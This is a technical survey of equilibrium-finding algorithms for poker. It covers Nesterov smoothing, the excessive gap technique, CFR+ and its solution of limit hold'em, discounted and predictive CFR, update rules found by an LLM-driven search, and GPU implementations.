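In the Kuhn example we can use the entropy function $d(b) = b\ln b + (1-b)\ln(1-b) + \ln 2$, which is zero at $b = 1/2$ and rises to $\ln 2$ at either extreme. Player two's smoothed best response is then to bluff with probability

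$$b = \frac{1}{1+e^{(3c-1)/(6\mu)}}.$$

| Player one calls with the 2 | Exact best response | Smoothed, μ = 0.1 | Smoothed, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Always bluff | Bluff 66% | Bluff 99.9% |
| 30% | Always bluff | Bluff 54% | Bluff 84% |
| 33⅓% | Indifferent | Bluff 50% | Bluff 50% |
| 40% | Never bluff | Bluff 42% | Bluff 3% |

The smoothed tent has a rounded top at $c = 1/3 + 2\mu\ln 2$. With $\mu = 0.01$, this is about 0.347, so player one calls slightly too often, which lowers player one's worst-case payoff by 0.0023 per hand. Player two's smoothed response at that point is to bluff exactly one time in three, as in the true equilibrium.

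Less smoothing gives a more accurate answer but makes the function harder to maximize. If $d$ ranges from zero to $\Omega$, then $f_\mu$ is never more than $\mu\Omega$ above $f$. But the gradient of $f_\mu$ can change at a rate of up to $\|A\|^2/(\varphi\mu)$, where $\|A\|$ measures the size of the payoffs, so halving $\mu$ doubles that limit.

Smoothing still helps because gradient methods are much faster on smooth functions. After $T$ iterations, the error of Nesterov's accelerated method is proportional to the sharpness of the bends divided by $T^2$. For a final error of ε, we can set $\mu$ proportional to ε, which makes the sharpness proportional to 1/ε. We then need $1/(\varepsilon T^2) \approx \varepsilon$, so $T$ grows like 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

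### Entropy on a game tree

To use this in poker, one needs a function $d$ on sequence-form strategies whose smoothed best response is cheap to compute, since the program computes it several times per iteration. Finding one was the main contribution of *Smoothing techniques for computing Nash equilibria of sequential games* (2008), by Hoda, Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm. They take an ordinary smoothing function for each information set, scale it by the probability that the player's own moves lead there, and add up the results. With entropy as the local function, this gives the dilated entropy

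$$d(x) = \sum_j \beta_j\, x_{p_j}\, d_j\!\left(\frac{x^j}{x_{p_j}}\right), \qquad d_j(z) = \sum_a z_a \ln z_a + \ln n_j.$$

Here $j$ runs over the player's information sets, $x^j$ holds the weights of the sequences that end with an action at $j$, and $x_{p_j}$ is the weight of the sequence leading to $j$. Dividing $x^j$ by $x_{p_j}$ gives the action probabilities at $j$. There are $n_j$ actions at $j$, and $\beta_j$ is a positive constant.

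An exact best response takes one pass up the tree. At each of the player's last decisions, the program picks the action with the highest value, then adds that value to the sequence leading there and moves up. With dilated entropy, the smoothed version works the same way. Take player one and let $g_a$ be the value of action $a$ at information set $j$, including whatever has come up from later decisions. The factor $x_{p_j}$ multiplies everything at $j$ equally, so it doesn't affect which local probabilities are best. Setting the derivative to zero gives a probability for each action proportional to

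$$e^{g_a/(\mu\beta_j)},$$

a rule known as softmax. The value that the program passes up is

$$V_j = \mu\beta_j \ln\left(\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_a e^{g_a/(\mu\beta_j)}\right),$$

which approaches the largest $g_a$ as $\mu$ shrinks to zero. No projection is necessary, because softmax always produces valid probabilities.

Suppose player one holds the 2 in Kuhn poker and player two still plays every action half the time. After player one checks, calling a bet is worth 0 and folding is worth −1/6. The case where player two also checks adds 0 on average, so checking is worth at most 0, while betting at the start is worth 1/6. An exact best response therefore bets every time and would call every bet after a check.

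*Faster algorithms for extensive-form game solving via improved smoothing functions* (Kroer, Waugh and colleagues, 2018) sets the constants $\beta_j$ to 2 at a player's last decisions. At earlier decisions, the constant is 2 plus twice the sum of the constants at the decisions that come next, which gives 6 for player one's first decision here. With $\mu = 0.05$, the smoothed response calls 84% of the time, and the value passed up to the first decision is −0.052 instead of 0. At that first decision, it bets 67% of the time. With $\mu = 0.005$, it almost always calls, and it bets 99.7% of the time at the first decision.

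The guaranteed convergence rate depends on the ratio of $\Omega$ to $\varphi$. With this choice, the bound on the number of iterations is proportional to $M^2 2^d \ln n$, where $M$ is the largest total of a strategy's weights, $d$ is the largest number of decisions a player makes in sequence, and $n$ is the largest number of actions at any of those decisions. The bound still doubles with each extra decision in the sequence.

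### The excessive gap technique

The accelerated method has to fix $\mu$ in advance, and with it the final accuracy. Nesterov's excessive gap technique instead smooths both players' problems and reduces the smoothing as it goes. Player one's smoothed worst case and player two's smoothed worst case are

$$f_{\mu_2}(x) = \min_y\left[x^\top A y + \mu_2 d_2(y)\right], \qquad \phi_{\mu_1}(y) = \max_x\left[x^\top A y - \mu_1 d_1(x)\right].$$

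Without smoothing, $f(x)$ is at most the value of the game and $\phi(y)$ is at least that value. The gap $\phi(y) - f(x)$ is twice the exploitability of the profile, and a solver has to bring it down to zero. Smoothing raises the first function and lowers the second. With enough of it they cross, so that

$$f_{\mu_2}(x) \ge \phi_{\mu_1}(y).$$

This is the excessive gap condition. It is useful because smoothing cannot have moved either function very far. The first rose by at most $\mu_2\Omega_2$ and the second fell by at most $\mu_1\Omega_1$, so whenever the condition holds,

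$$\phi(y) - f(x) \le \mu_1\Omega_1 + \mu_2\Omega_2.$$

The algorithm starts with so much smoothing that the condition is easy to satisfy, then reduces $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ while keeping it true. A step that reduces $\mu_1$ uses a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and goes as follows:

1. Compute player one's smoothed best response to $y$, and mix it into $x$ with weight $\tau$ to get a trial strategy $\hat x$.
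2. Compute player two's smoothed best response to $\hat x$, and mix it into $y$ with weight $\tau$. The result is the new $y$.
3. Starting from player one's smoothed best response in step 1, take a gradient step against player two's smoothed best response in step 2. Mix the outcome into the old $x$ with weight $\tau$ to get the new $x$.
4. Multiply $\mu_1$ by $1-\tau$.

The next step swaps the players and reduces $\mu_2$. The gradient step in 3 also needs no projection, because the same softmax pass computes it from a shifted list of values.

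Nesterov proved that a step preserves the condition if

$$\frac{\tau^2}{1-\tau} \le \frac{\varphi_1\varphi_2\,\mu_1\mu_2}{\|A\|^2}.$$

So $\tau$ has to shrink along with the smoothing, and the question is how fast. Let $\mu_1\mu_2$ start at $2\|A\|^2/(\varphi_1\varphi_2)$ and use $\tau = 2/(t+3)$ in step $t$, counting from zero. Each step multiplies the product $\mu_1\mu_2$ by $1-\tau = (t+1)/(t+3)$. Over $T$ steps most of the factors cancel:

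$$\frac13\cdot\frac24\cdot\frac35\cdots\frac{T}{T+2} = \frac{2}{(T+1)(T+2)}.$$

At step $t$ the right side of Nesterov's inequality is then $4/((t+1)(t+2))$ and the left side is $4/((t+1)(t+3))$, so every step is allowed. The product of the two smoothing parameters falls like $1/T^2$, and if the terms $\mu_1\Omega_1$ and $\mu_2\Omega_2$ stay about equal, each falls like $1/T$. Their sum gives the bound

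$$\phi(y)-f(x) \le \frac{4\|A\|}{T+1}\sqrt{\frac{\Omega_1\Omega_2}{\varphi_1\varphi_2}}.$$

Unlike in CFR, the current pair of strategies is the method's output. It is already a running average, because each step mixes new strategies into the old ones. With this schedule, the weight of each contribution is proportional to its iteration number.

CFR's bound falls as $1/\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, CFR therefore needs on the order of a million iterations to reach an error of 0.001, and EGT needs on the order of a thousand. Halving the error quadruples the number of iterations for CFR but only doubles it for EGT.

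An iteration takes different amounts of work in the two methods, though. EGT as described goes through the whole game several times per iteration, while the entire 2007 CFR run on the ten-bucket abstraction, which sampled deals, visited only about as many states as 22 full passes would. A $1/T$ guarantee is very weak after so few passes.

### Carnegie Mellon's programs

In 2007 the Carnegie Mellon group used EGT to find approximate equilibria of games with about 10<sup>10</sup> nodes, roughly a thousand times larger than earlier algorithms could handle.

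Much of the gain came from not storing the payoff matrix. In poker, if someone folds, the betting alone determines the payoff. In a showdown, the betting determines how much is at stake and the cards determine who wins it. The 30 nonzero entries of the Kuhn matrix can therefore be computed from five stakes, one for each course of the betting, and two small tables of card pairs, one with the probability of each deal and one that also records who wins.

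This saves almost nothing in Kuhn poker. But the ten-bucket abstraction has 10<sup>8</sup> pairs of bucket labels on the river and thousands of betting sequences. The full matrix would need on the order of 10<sup>12</sup> entries, while the separate tables need a few hundred million numbers. A program can multiply a strategy by the tables without building the full matrix. The 2010 journal version of *Smoothing Techniques for Computing Nash Equilibria of Sequential Games* credits these decomposed representations with making drastically larger games possible.

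The limit program GS3 was these methods' first result in competitive poker. According to Gilpin and colleagues, it was the first program produced by analyzing all four betting rounds in one run instead of in separate phases. They chose its bucket counts partly by testing how large a game EGT could handle, and they capped the betting at three raises per round so they could use more buckets.

Tartanian, the no-limit program, used EGT with 10, 150, 750 and 3,750 buckets in the four rounds. Nearly all the computing time went into multiplying strategies by the payoff matrix, and the code for this depended on which bets the abstraction allowed. Gilpin and colleagues therefore wrote a generator that turns a description of the betting into a C++ program with one line for each way the betting can end. Each line multiplies a strategy weight by a probability and a number of chips.

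Less than a week before the 2007 competition, the team found a bug in the equilibrium-finding code and had to enter a version that could not bet half the pot. In the extra matches among the top three, that version beat Alberta's Hyperborean and lost to BluffBot.

By then the group had added two heuristics that made EGT about ten times faster while keeping its guarantee. One tries a larger $\tau$ than the schedule allows, checks whether the excessive gap condition still holds, and reduces $\tau$ if it doesn't. The other keeps the two smoothing parameters in balance so that neither player's problem lags behind. Carnegie Mellon nevertheless turned to CFR for its later champion programs. As Waugh and Bagnell put it, the two lines of work developed in relative isolation.

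### A test on endgames from Libratus

For a decade after that, nobody compared the two families on a large game that people play. On smaller games such as Leduc hold'em, EGT with well-chosen smoothing had done better than ordinary CFR. In 2018, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, in *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique*, tried both on two river endgames that Libratus had faced in its matches. In these endgames, every hand was kept distinct and Libratus could choose from seven sizes for its first bet, from a quarter of the pot to all-in.

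| | Endgame 2 | Endgame 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pot at the start (big blind of $100) | $2,100 | $3,750 |
| Length of the two players' strategy vectors | 140,000 and 144,000 | 43,000 and 86,000 |
| Leaves | 176 million | 54 million |

All the algorithms ran on the same graphics processor. The two versions of EGT both used a hand-tuned starting value for the smoothing and always reduced the larger parameter first, and one also took the aggressive steps described above. The competitors were ordinary CFR, CFR with a rule that resets negative regret totals to zero, and CFR+, which combines that rule with an average that favors later iterations.

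The target was a gap of 1 mbb/g between the players' best-response payoffs, which is an exploitability of 0.5 mbb/g. Aggressive EGT and CFR+ both reached it in about 400 iterations in each endgame. In Endgame 7, plain EGT and the other two versions of CFR took about 3,000. In Endgame 2, plain EGT was the slowest, though its error was falling more steeply than theirs by the end. Kroer and colleagues suspected that a poor starting value for the smoothing had slowed it.

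Comparing the methods by iteration count favors EGT, because CFR computes two gradients per iteration, plain EGT three and aggressive EGT four. Aggressive EGT uses the fourth gradient to check the excessive gap condition, and about 15 failed checks added a little more computation. CFR+ reached the target after about 800 gradients and aggressive EGT after about 1,800. Kroer and colleagues describe their method as within a factor of two of CFR+, but the ratio here is slightly more than two. Ordinary CFR needed about 6,000 gradients in Endgame 7, far more than aggressive EGT but fewer than plain EGT, which needed about 9,000.

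The experiment covered only two endgames and the tuning was light, so a better EGT might have closed the gap. It does show that EGT's $1/T$ guarantee did not decide the outcome at this accuracy. Every version of CFR did far better than its own bound, CFR+ most of all. The guarantee might matter at much higher accuracy, since CFR+ was beginning to slow down toward the end of the run on Endgame 7, whereas EGT cannot do worse than its $1/T$ bound.

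### First-order methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have also improved on the $1/T$ rate itself. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes a 2012 method by Gilpin and coauthors that runs Nesterov's smoothing repeatedly. The corners that caused trouble earlier now help, because the worst-case payoff falls away from its peak with at least some minimum slope δ. Once the error is ε, an optimal strategy is therefore at most ε/δ away. Each restart can search a region half the size of the last, and halving the error always takes about the same number of iterations. The total number of iterations grows only like $(\|A\|/\delta)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. In the Kuhn example δ was 1/6, but in a large game it may be so small that the advantage disappears.

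Dilated smoothing functions are still the standard tool, although EGT no longer is. *Rapid Learning in Constrained Minimax Games with Negative Momentum* (2025) uses them in simpler gradient methods. It adds a correction based on earlier steps and applies the same idea to CFR+. As with EGT, each update takes one pass up the tree.

*Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration* (2026) settles how regret must depend on the shape of a player's decision tree. The dependence is through the logarithm of the number of deterministic plans, which is only about 200 for Leduc hold'em, even though the game has more than 10<sup>86</sup> plans. The paper mentions excessive-gap methods as one way to solve large games, but it lists many more results on regret minimization.

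EGT's theoretical lead over the CFR family has also narrowed. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves that CFR can keep its total regret below a constant if it uses certain newer rules at each information set. Average regret and the exploitability of the average strategies then fall like $1/T$. The proof requires the game to have an equilibrium that reaches every decision with positive probability. Kuhn poker has one for any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. Hold'em probably doesn't, since good players never take some lines with some hands. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) proves that a related rule converges linearly, meaning that the error of the current strategy eventually shrinks by a constant factor per iteration.

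## How did regret minimization become fast enough to solve limit hold'em?

By 2012, CFR had solved simplified versions of limit hold'em with up to 3.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> information sets. The full game has 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup> even after merging equivalent suits, about 360 times as many. In July 2014, Oskari Tammelin published a short report on a faster variant, CFR+. Six months later, Tammelin and three Alberta researchers announced that they had used it to solve limit hold'em.

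### Three changes to CFR

Ordinary CFR never plays an action with a negative regret total while another action's total is positive, but it keeps the negative total, which can go on falling. CFR+ resets it to zero. If $r^t(a)$ is the new regret for action $a$ in iteration $t$, the stored total becomes

$$Q^t(a)=\max\{Q^{t-1}(a)+r^t(a),\;0\},$$

and the next strategy plays each action in proportion to its total.

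Suppose a player can check or bet. Checking always earns 0, while betting loses 1 in each of the first ten iterations and earns 1 in every later one because the opponent has started folding. In the first iteration, the player bets half the time and earns −1/2, so the regrets are +1/2 for checking and −1/2 for betting. The player then checks in each of the next nine iterations, and each adds a regret of −1 for betting. After ten iterations, the total regret for betting is −9.5 in CFR and 0 in CFR+.

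| Good iterations so far | CFR total for betting | CFR bets | CFR+ total for betting | CFR+ bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.5 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −8.5 | 0% | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | −7.5 | 0% | 1.33 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 100% |
| 11 | 1 | 100% | 1.33 | 100% |

CFR takes eleven good iterations to switch completely and misses out on 10.5 units in the meantime, while CFR+ takes two and misses out on 1.33.

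The cut-off doesn't weaken regret matching's guarantee. Replacing a negative total with zero can only raise it, so $Q^t(a)$ is never below the true regret total. The earlier argument about sums of squares still applies, so $Q^T(a)$, and therefore the true total, stays below $\Delta\sqrt{|A|T}$.

In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues also proved a guarantee that ordinary regret matching lacks. Over any stretch of iterations, the regret for an action is at most the increase in its $Q$. Since $Q$ is never negative, that increase is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|T}$. A player's total regret is therefore at most $k\Delta\sqrt{|A|T}$, even compared with someone who could change actions $k-1$ times with hindsight. Ordinary regret matching can exceed this bound even when the comparison allows only one change. In the example, over $n$ bad iterations followed by $n$ good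 ones, it would lose about $n$ units compared with a player who switched at the right moment, so its average loss would not shrink as $n$ grows.

The second change is to the order of updates. In CFR as Zinkevich and colleagues described it, both players update at the same time, from the same pair of strategies. In CFR+, one player updates first, and the other then computes regrets against the new strategy. Li and Huang compared the two orders in 2026 on twelve games with four update rules. After 1,000 iterations, updating in turn gave lower exploitability in 44 of the 48 comparisons. It takes about twice as much work per iteration, but exploitability was still lower in 41 comparisons after they adjusted for the extra work.

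The third change is that CFR+ gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$ in the average strategy. After 100 iterations, the last ten make up 19% of the average and the first ten 1%. This weighting makes ordinary CFR worse, according to Tammelin and colleagues, but it helps CFR+, whose later strategies are usually much better than its early ones. The best known error bound for CFR+ is nevertheless twice as large as CFR's.

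CFR+ also goes through the whole tree in every iteration, whereas most CFR programs of the time sampled it.

In *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, Tammelin (2014) tested the method on one-card poker with decks of various sizes. CFR+ needed less than a tenth as many iterations as CFR to bring exploitability below a thousandth of a bet per hand, and the difference was similar in a no-limit hold'em subgame that started on the flop. Ordinary CFR also updated the players in turn in these tests, so the gains came from the cut-off and the weighting. In Rhode Island hold'em, the later team found that the cut-off helped on its own and the weighting helped further.

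| Game | Target exploitability | CFR iterations | CFR+ iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies with uneven payoffs | 0.001 | 3,539 | 343 |
| Random games with 1,000 choices per player | 0.001 | 510 | 83 |
| Random games with 1,000 choices per player | 0.0001 | more than 10,000 | 331 |

### A gap in the proof

The proof that low regret leads to an equilibrium assumes that both players measure regret against the same sequence of strategy pairs. Updating the players in turn breaks this assumption because player two's regrets then depend on player one's next strategy. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm noticed that the published proof for CFR+ did not account for this, and gave a counterexample.

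Each player picks 0 or 1, and player two pays player one 1 unit if both pick 1. If both players alternate between 0 and 1 across iterations, starting with 0, player one collects every time player two picks 1, so player one has no regret. Player two's regrets use player one's next choice, which is always the opposite of player two's current one. By that measure, player two never pays and has no regret either. Yet both average strategies pick 1 half the time. Against them, player one could win 1/2 by always picking 1, and player two could avoid paying anything by always picking 0. The exploitability is 1/4 however long the players continue.

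*Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) repaired the proof by showing that the gap between the two best-response payoffs is at most the sum of the players' average regrets, minus the average amount by which each update improves player one's payoff against player two's current strategy. In the counterexample, every second update lowers player one's payoff from 1 to 0, so the average improvement is −1/2 and the bound is 1/2, which equals the gap. Regret matching never makes such a harmful update, with or without the cut-off, so the extra term cannot make the bound worse and the original guarantee for CFR+ holds. The error didn't put the solution of limit hold'em in doubt either, because the exploitability of the finished strategy had been measured directly.

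### Fitting limit hold'em on a cluster

At four bytes per number, CFR's regret and average-strategy totals for limit hold'em would have taken up 262 terabytes.

CFR+ made the data easier to compress because many of its regret totals are exactly zero. Tammelin and colleagues multiplied each remaining value by a scaling factor and truncated the result to an integer. They then sorted the public cards by how many suits could still make a flush, and the private cards by their average chance of winning. Neighboring entries then tended to have similar values, so the program could predict each number from the ones before it and store only the error. This compressed the data by a factor of about 13. The run used 10.9 terabytes of disk space, not counting the average strategy.

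The scaling factor needed careful tuning. In trials of eleven settings on Rhode Island hold'em, the four coarsest did not reach an exploitability of 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations. Finer settings took more memory, but very coarse ones could too, because they needed more iterations, which led to larger regret totals.

Compression also suited a method that updates the entire tree in order, because a program that sampled random parts of it would have had to unpack and repack whole blocks of data to change a few numbers.

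The team divided the game after the second betting round. Sixty-three betting sequences and 1,755 distinct flops give 110,565 subgames, which they spread over 199 machines. Another machine handled the start of the game. In each iteration, it sent the others the probability of each player reaching each subgame with each possible hand, and they returned the counterfactual values. There were at most 2,352 of these numbers per subgame, so sending them took little time. Reading and writing the disks added about 5% to the running time.

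The cluster had 4,800 processor cores. One iteration took an average of 61 minutes, and the program ran 1,579 iterations in 68.5 days, the equivalent of about 900 years on a single core. Ordinary CFR would have taken almost two years on the same cluster if it had needed ten times as many iterations, as it did in several smaller games.

Bowling and colleagues used the strategy from the last iteration instead of the average. CFR's theory gives no reason to expect this to work, but with CFR+ the current strategy often approaches an equilibrium without averaging. They report that they also computed an average but discarded it because it was more exploitable.

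### Essentially weakly solved

The resulting program, Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, compared with 37 mbb/g for the closest earlier approximation. The figure for Cepheus comes from a best-response calculation over the full game.

The same calculation gives the value of the game to within 2 mbb/g. On average, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g as the dealer against any opponent, and loses at most 89.7 mbb/g as the non-dealer. With perfect play, the dealer's advantage therefore lies between these numbers. In heads-up play, the dealer posts the small blind and acts last in every round after the first.

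Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". The terminology comes from Victor Allis's work on solving board games. Finding a game's value solves it ultra-weakly, finding a strategy that secures that value from the start solves it weakly, and finding such a strategy for every position solves it strongly. Strong solutions don't make sense in poker because the value of a position mid-hand depends on how the players reached it.

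"Essentially" refers to the lifetime test described earlier. Cepheus approximates an equilibrium, with exploitability just below the 1 mbb/g threshold, so even someone with a lifetime of results could not reliably distinguish it from perfect play.

Cepheus's strategy addresses some old disagreements among players. As the dealer, it calls with its first action only 0.06% of the time, and no more than 0.5% of the time with any one hand. As the dealer, it also makes the last allowed raise in the first round less than 0.01% of the time, although some strong players do this with many hands. As the non-dealer, it folds fewer hands than most people do. Other equilibria may play differently, so these choices are not necessarily the only correct ones.

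Visitors to the team's website then played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus and lost an average of 170 mbb/g. Many were probably weak players. To estimate how the better players did, Bowling and colleagues took the 821 users who had played at least 500 hands, ranked them by their results on half of their hands, and measured their losses on the other half, so a lucky streak that improved a player's rank couldn't also improve the measured result. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/g.

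### Discounting early mistakes

CFR+ can be slow when some actions are terrible. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) gives the example of a player choosing between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first iteration, the player picks each action a third of the time and earns about −333,333. The regrets are then 333,333 for the first action and 333,334 for the second. The first action is worse, but the player keeps choosing it almost half the time because the third action's payoff gave both actions large regrets in the first iteration.

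The new regrets are always at right angles to the totals, as the proof of regret matching shows, so the length of the totals vector hardly changes from its starting value of $333{,}333\sqrt2$, or about 471,400. When the first total reaches zero, the second must therefore be about 471,400. The second total gains 1 on the first in each iteration, because the second action pays 1 more, so the first total takes about 471,400 iterations to reach zero. Brown and Sandholm's exact count is 471,407.

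In their linear CFR, iteration $t$ has weight $t$ in both the regrets and the average strategy. The difference between the totals then grows like $T^2/2$ and reaches 471,400 after about 970 iterations, which again matches their count. Equivalently, one can multiply all the totals by $t/(t+1)$ in each iteration, so that old regrets gradually fade.

After each iteration $t$, Discounted CFR multiplies positive regret totals by $t^\alpha/(t^\alpha+1)$ and negative ones by $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$. It gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t^\gamma$ in the average strategy. Brown and Sandholm recommend $\alpha=3/2$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=2$.

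| Method | Multiplier for positive totals | Multiplier for negative totals | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CFR+ | 1 | 0 | $t$ |
| Linear CFR | $t/(t+1)$ | $t/(t+1)$ | $t$ |
| Discounted CFR | $t^{3/2}/(t^{3/2}+1)$ | 1/2 | $t^2$ |

With these settings, positive totals lose 3% in iteration 10 but only 0.1% in iteration 100. Halving the negative totals has almost the same effect as the cut-off in CFR+. In the betting example, the total never falls below −2, so two good iterations are enough to make it positive.

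They tested the methods on four subgames that Libratus had faced in no-limit hold'em, two starting on the turn and two on the river. Players could bet half the pot, the whole pot or all their chips at the start of a round, and the whole pot or all their chips after that. Discounted CFR was usually two to three times faster than CFR+, even though they had improved CFR+ by weighting iteration $t$ by $t^2$ in its average strategy. In five-card Goofspiel the two methods were about equally fast.

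Linear CFR did best in the two subgames with only 500 dollars in the pot, where players could lose up to 20,000 dollars and mistakes were therefore especially expensive. Over very long runs, however, it fell behind CFR+. Combining linear weights with the cut-off at zero did worse than either method alone, even though the combined method has the same error bound as linear CFR.

### Predicting the next regrets

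Predictive CFR+ keeps the cut-off but adds a forecast of the next regrets to the totals before choosing each strategy. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, forecast that the next payoffs will be the same as the last ones. In effect, the latest regret counts twice when the program chooses a strategy but only once in the stored total. In the betting example, the totals after one good iteration are 1 for betting and 1/2 for checking. Adding the latest regrets of 1 and 0 gives 2 and 1/2, so the player bets 80% of the time instead of 67%.

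The method also updates the players in turn and weights the strategy from iteration $t$ by $t^2$ in its average. Each iteration takes almost the same amount of computation as in CFR+, and the regret bound shrinks as the forecasts improve.

Farina and colleagues tested it on 18 games. In Battleship and in a pursuit game, its error after 500 iterations was between a thousand and a million times smaller than that of CFR+ or the discounted methods. In Goofspiel it was three to ten times smaller. Liar's Dice was the only game outside poker in which discounted CFR did about as well.

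Predictive CFR+ was also the fastest method on Kuhn poker, but discounted CFR was fastest on Leduc hold'em and on a river endgame from Libratus's matches. On the endgame, predictive CFR+ did about as well as CFR+, and slightly worse once CFR+ also used $t^2$ weights. Farina and colleagues link these results to the forecasts, which became extremely accurate in Battleship but remained much less accurate in the endgame.

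### Update rules found by a language model

Researchers designed all of these rules by hand. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) searched for new ones with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed three parts of a CFR program: how it adds up regrets, how it turns them into a strategy, and how it averages the strategies. The search started from CFR+ and scored each version by its exploitability on four small games.

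The winning program, VAD-CFR, was complicated. Among other things, it tracked how much the regrets fluctuated and adjusted its discounts accordingly. The team compared it with seven known methods on 18 games, including the four used in the search. After 1,000 iterations, it had the lowest exploitability on 15 of them.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the program to see which ones mattered. Three were important on the 14 games that the search had not used:

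- Leaving the first 500 iterations out of the average lowered exploitability by a factor of about 100.
- Discounting positive and negative regrets differently lowered it by a factor of about 12.
- Predicting the next regrets lowered it by a factor of about 8.

WOP-CFR, a simplified version with only these features, was about 24% less exploitable than the full program on the games not used in the search, but about six times more exploitable on the four games that were. The full program's extra complexity had mostly fitted it to those four games.

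None of the three ideas is new. Tammelin's 2014 report already included a delay before averaging, and the other two come from discounted and predictive CFR. Setting the exponent $\beta$ to −0.1 instead of 0 only lowers the multiplier on negative regrets from 1/2 at the start to 1/3 after 1,000 iterations, so the discounting is close to what Brown and Sandholm recommended, although Li and colleagues describe it as extreme. Their contribution was to find a combination that worked well. The delay probably suits the test conditions, since 500 iterations is exactly half of the run. The paper contains no proof of convergence and reports only one run of the search.

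### Solving whole games on graphics processors

A graphics processor can do thousands of simple calculations at once, but CFR consists of many tiny steps that depend on each other. Starting each step on the processor can take longer than doing its arithmetic.

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrote the algorithm as a series of sparse matrix multiplications, one for each level of a player's decision tree. They ran it on a graphics processor and compared it with the C++ version of CFR in OpenSpiel, a standard research library, running on an ordinary processor. The new program was 360 times slower on Kuhn poker, which has 58 nodes, and 1.9 times slower on Leduc hold'em, but about 4,100 times faster on a version of Battleship with 52 million nodes. OpenSpiel is not an especially fast baseline, and Kim and Sandholm acknowledge that comparing the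 two kinds of processor is not entirely fair.

Li and Huang's GPU-CFR goes further by working out the whole sequence of operations in advance. The tree doesn't change during a run, so their program converts it into flat arrays once, records the steps of an iteration, and replays them with a single command. They compared it with Kim and Sandholm's program on the same graphics processor, and with LiteEFG, a fast single-core C++ solver.

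| Game | Nodes, without chance nodes | GPU-CFR | Kim and Sandholm | LiteEFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 54 | 0.113 ms | 9.1 ms | 0.008 ms |
| Leduc hold'em | 9,300 | 0.304 ms | 12.9 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Battleship | 209,941 | 0.380 ms | 14.4 ms | 81 ms |
| No-limit turn subgame | 433,610 | 0.397 ms | 11.9 ms | 102 ms |

Per iteration, GPU-CFR was between 30 and 80 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's program across eight games. Most of this advantage came from reorganizing the data. Even on eight ordinary processor cores, Li and Huang's program was between 2 and 51 times faster per iteration than Kim and Sandholm's was on a graphics processor.

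GPU-CFR lost its advantage in the largest test, a 36-million-node endgame from Libratus's matches in which nearly all the nodes were leaves. It took 13.9 seconds to run 1,000 iterations, while Kim and Sandholm's program took 11.8. Li and Huang also report that GPU-CFR ran the same number of iterations 870 times faster than LiteEFG in this endgame. But after 200 iterations, LiteEFG's strategy was exploitable for 12.3 chips and GPU-CFR's for 77.2. GPU-CFR needed about 1,000 iterations to reach a similar accuracy, so it was closer to 200 times faster at reaching that accuracy.

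Neither program makes it possible to solve much larger games, because the whole tree has to fit in the processor's memory. GPU-CFR used about 570 bytes per node in Li and Huang's measurements. At that rate, a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold about 140 million nodes, whereas limit hold'em has more than 10<sup>17</sup> states.

### From test games to large games

CFR+ was fast in one-card poker and remained fast in limit hold'em, a game many orders of magnitude larger. The evidence for the later methods is more mixed. Li and Huang ran four of them on the same program for 1,000 iterations, updating the players in turn. The table shows how many times lower the exploitability was than with ordinary CFR.

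| Game | CFR+ | Discounted CFR | Predictive CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 7 | 3 | 28,000 |
| Goofspiel, five cards | 37 | 53 | 232 |
| Goofspiel, six cards | 44 | 47 | 56 |
| Battleship | 5 | 5 | 18,000 |
| No-limit river subgame | 9 | 63 | 10 |
| No-limit turn subgame | 56 | 194 | 53 |

Predictive CFR+ did far better than CFR+ in Kuhn poker but no better in the no-limit subgames. Its advantage also shrank considerably when Goofspiel grew from five cards to six. Game size doesn't fully explain the difference, because prediction helped in Battleship, which has more nodes than the river subgame. Results on Kuhn poker or Battleship are therefore a poor guide to how an algorithm will perform in hold'em.

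Discounted CFR performed best on both no-limit subgames, which agrees with Brown and Sandholm's results. These subgames were only parts of the game, and Li and Huang's versions included only a few of the possible hands. The rules from AlphaEvolve have not been tested even on subgames like these. Li and colleagues limited their experiments to games with fewer than 350,000 information sets so that they could compute exploitability exactly.

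The game tree of full no-limit hold'em is too large for any program to go through, so solvers have to sample it. The cut-off and the linear average in CFR+ don't improve Monte Carlo CFR, but Brown and Sandholm found that discounting does. They divided each run into periods of ten million visited nodes and multiplied all the totals by $n/(n+1)$ after the $n$-th period. Averaged over 100 runs, this was faster than ordinary Monte Carlo CFR on both river subgames they tried, especially the one where mistakes lose more chips.

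## How are the two families related, and why did regret minimization win in practice?

Slumbot, Cepheus and the programs that later beat professionals at no-limit hold'em all used some form of CFR, even though the gradient method EGT has a better convergence guarantee. EGT guarantees an error that falls like $1/T$, while CFR and CFR+ guarantee only $1/\sqrt T$. Kroer and colleagues call this a "puzzling gap between theory and practice".

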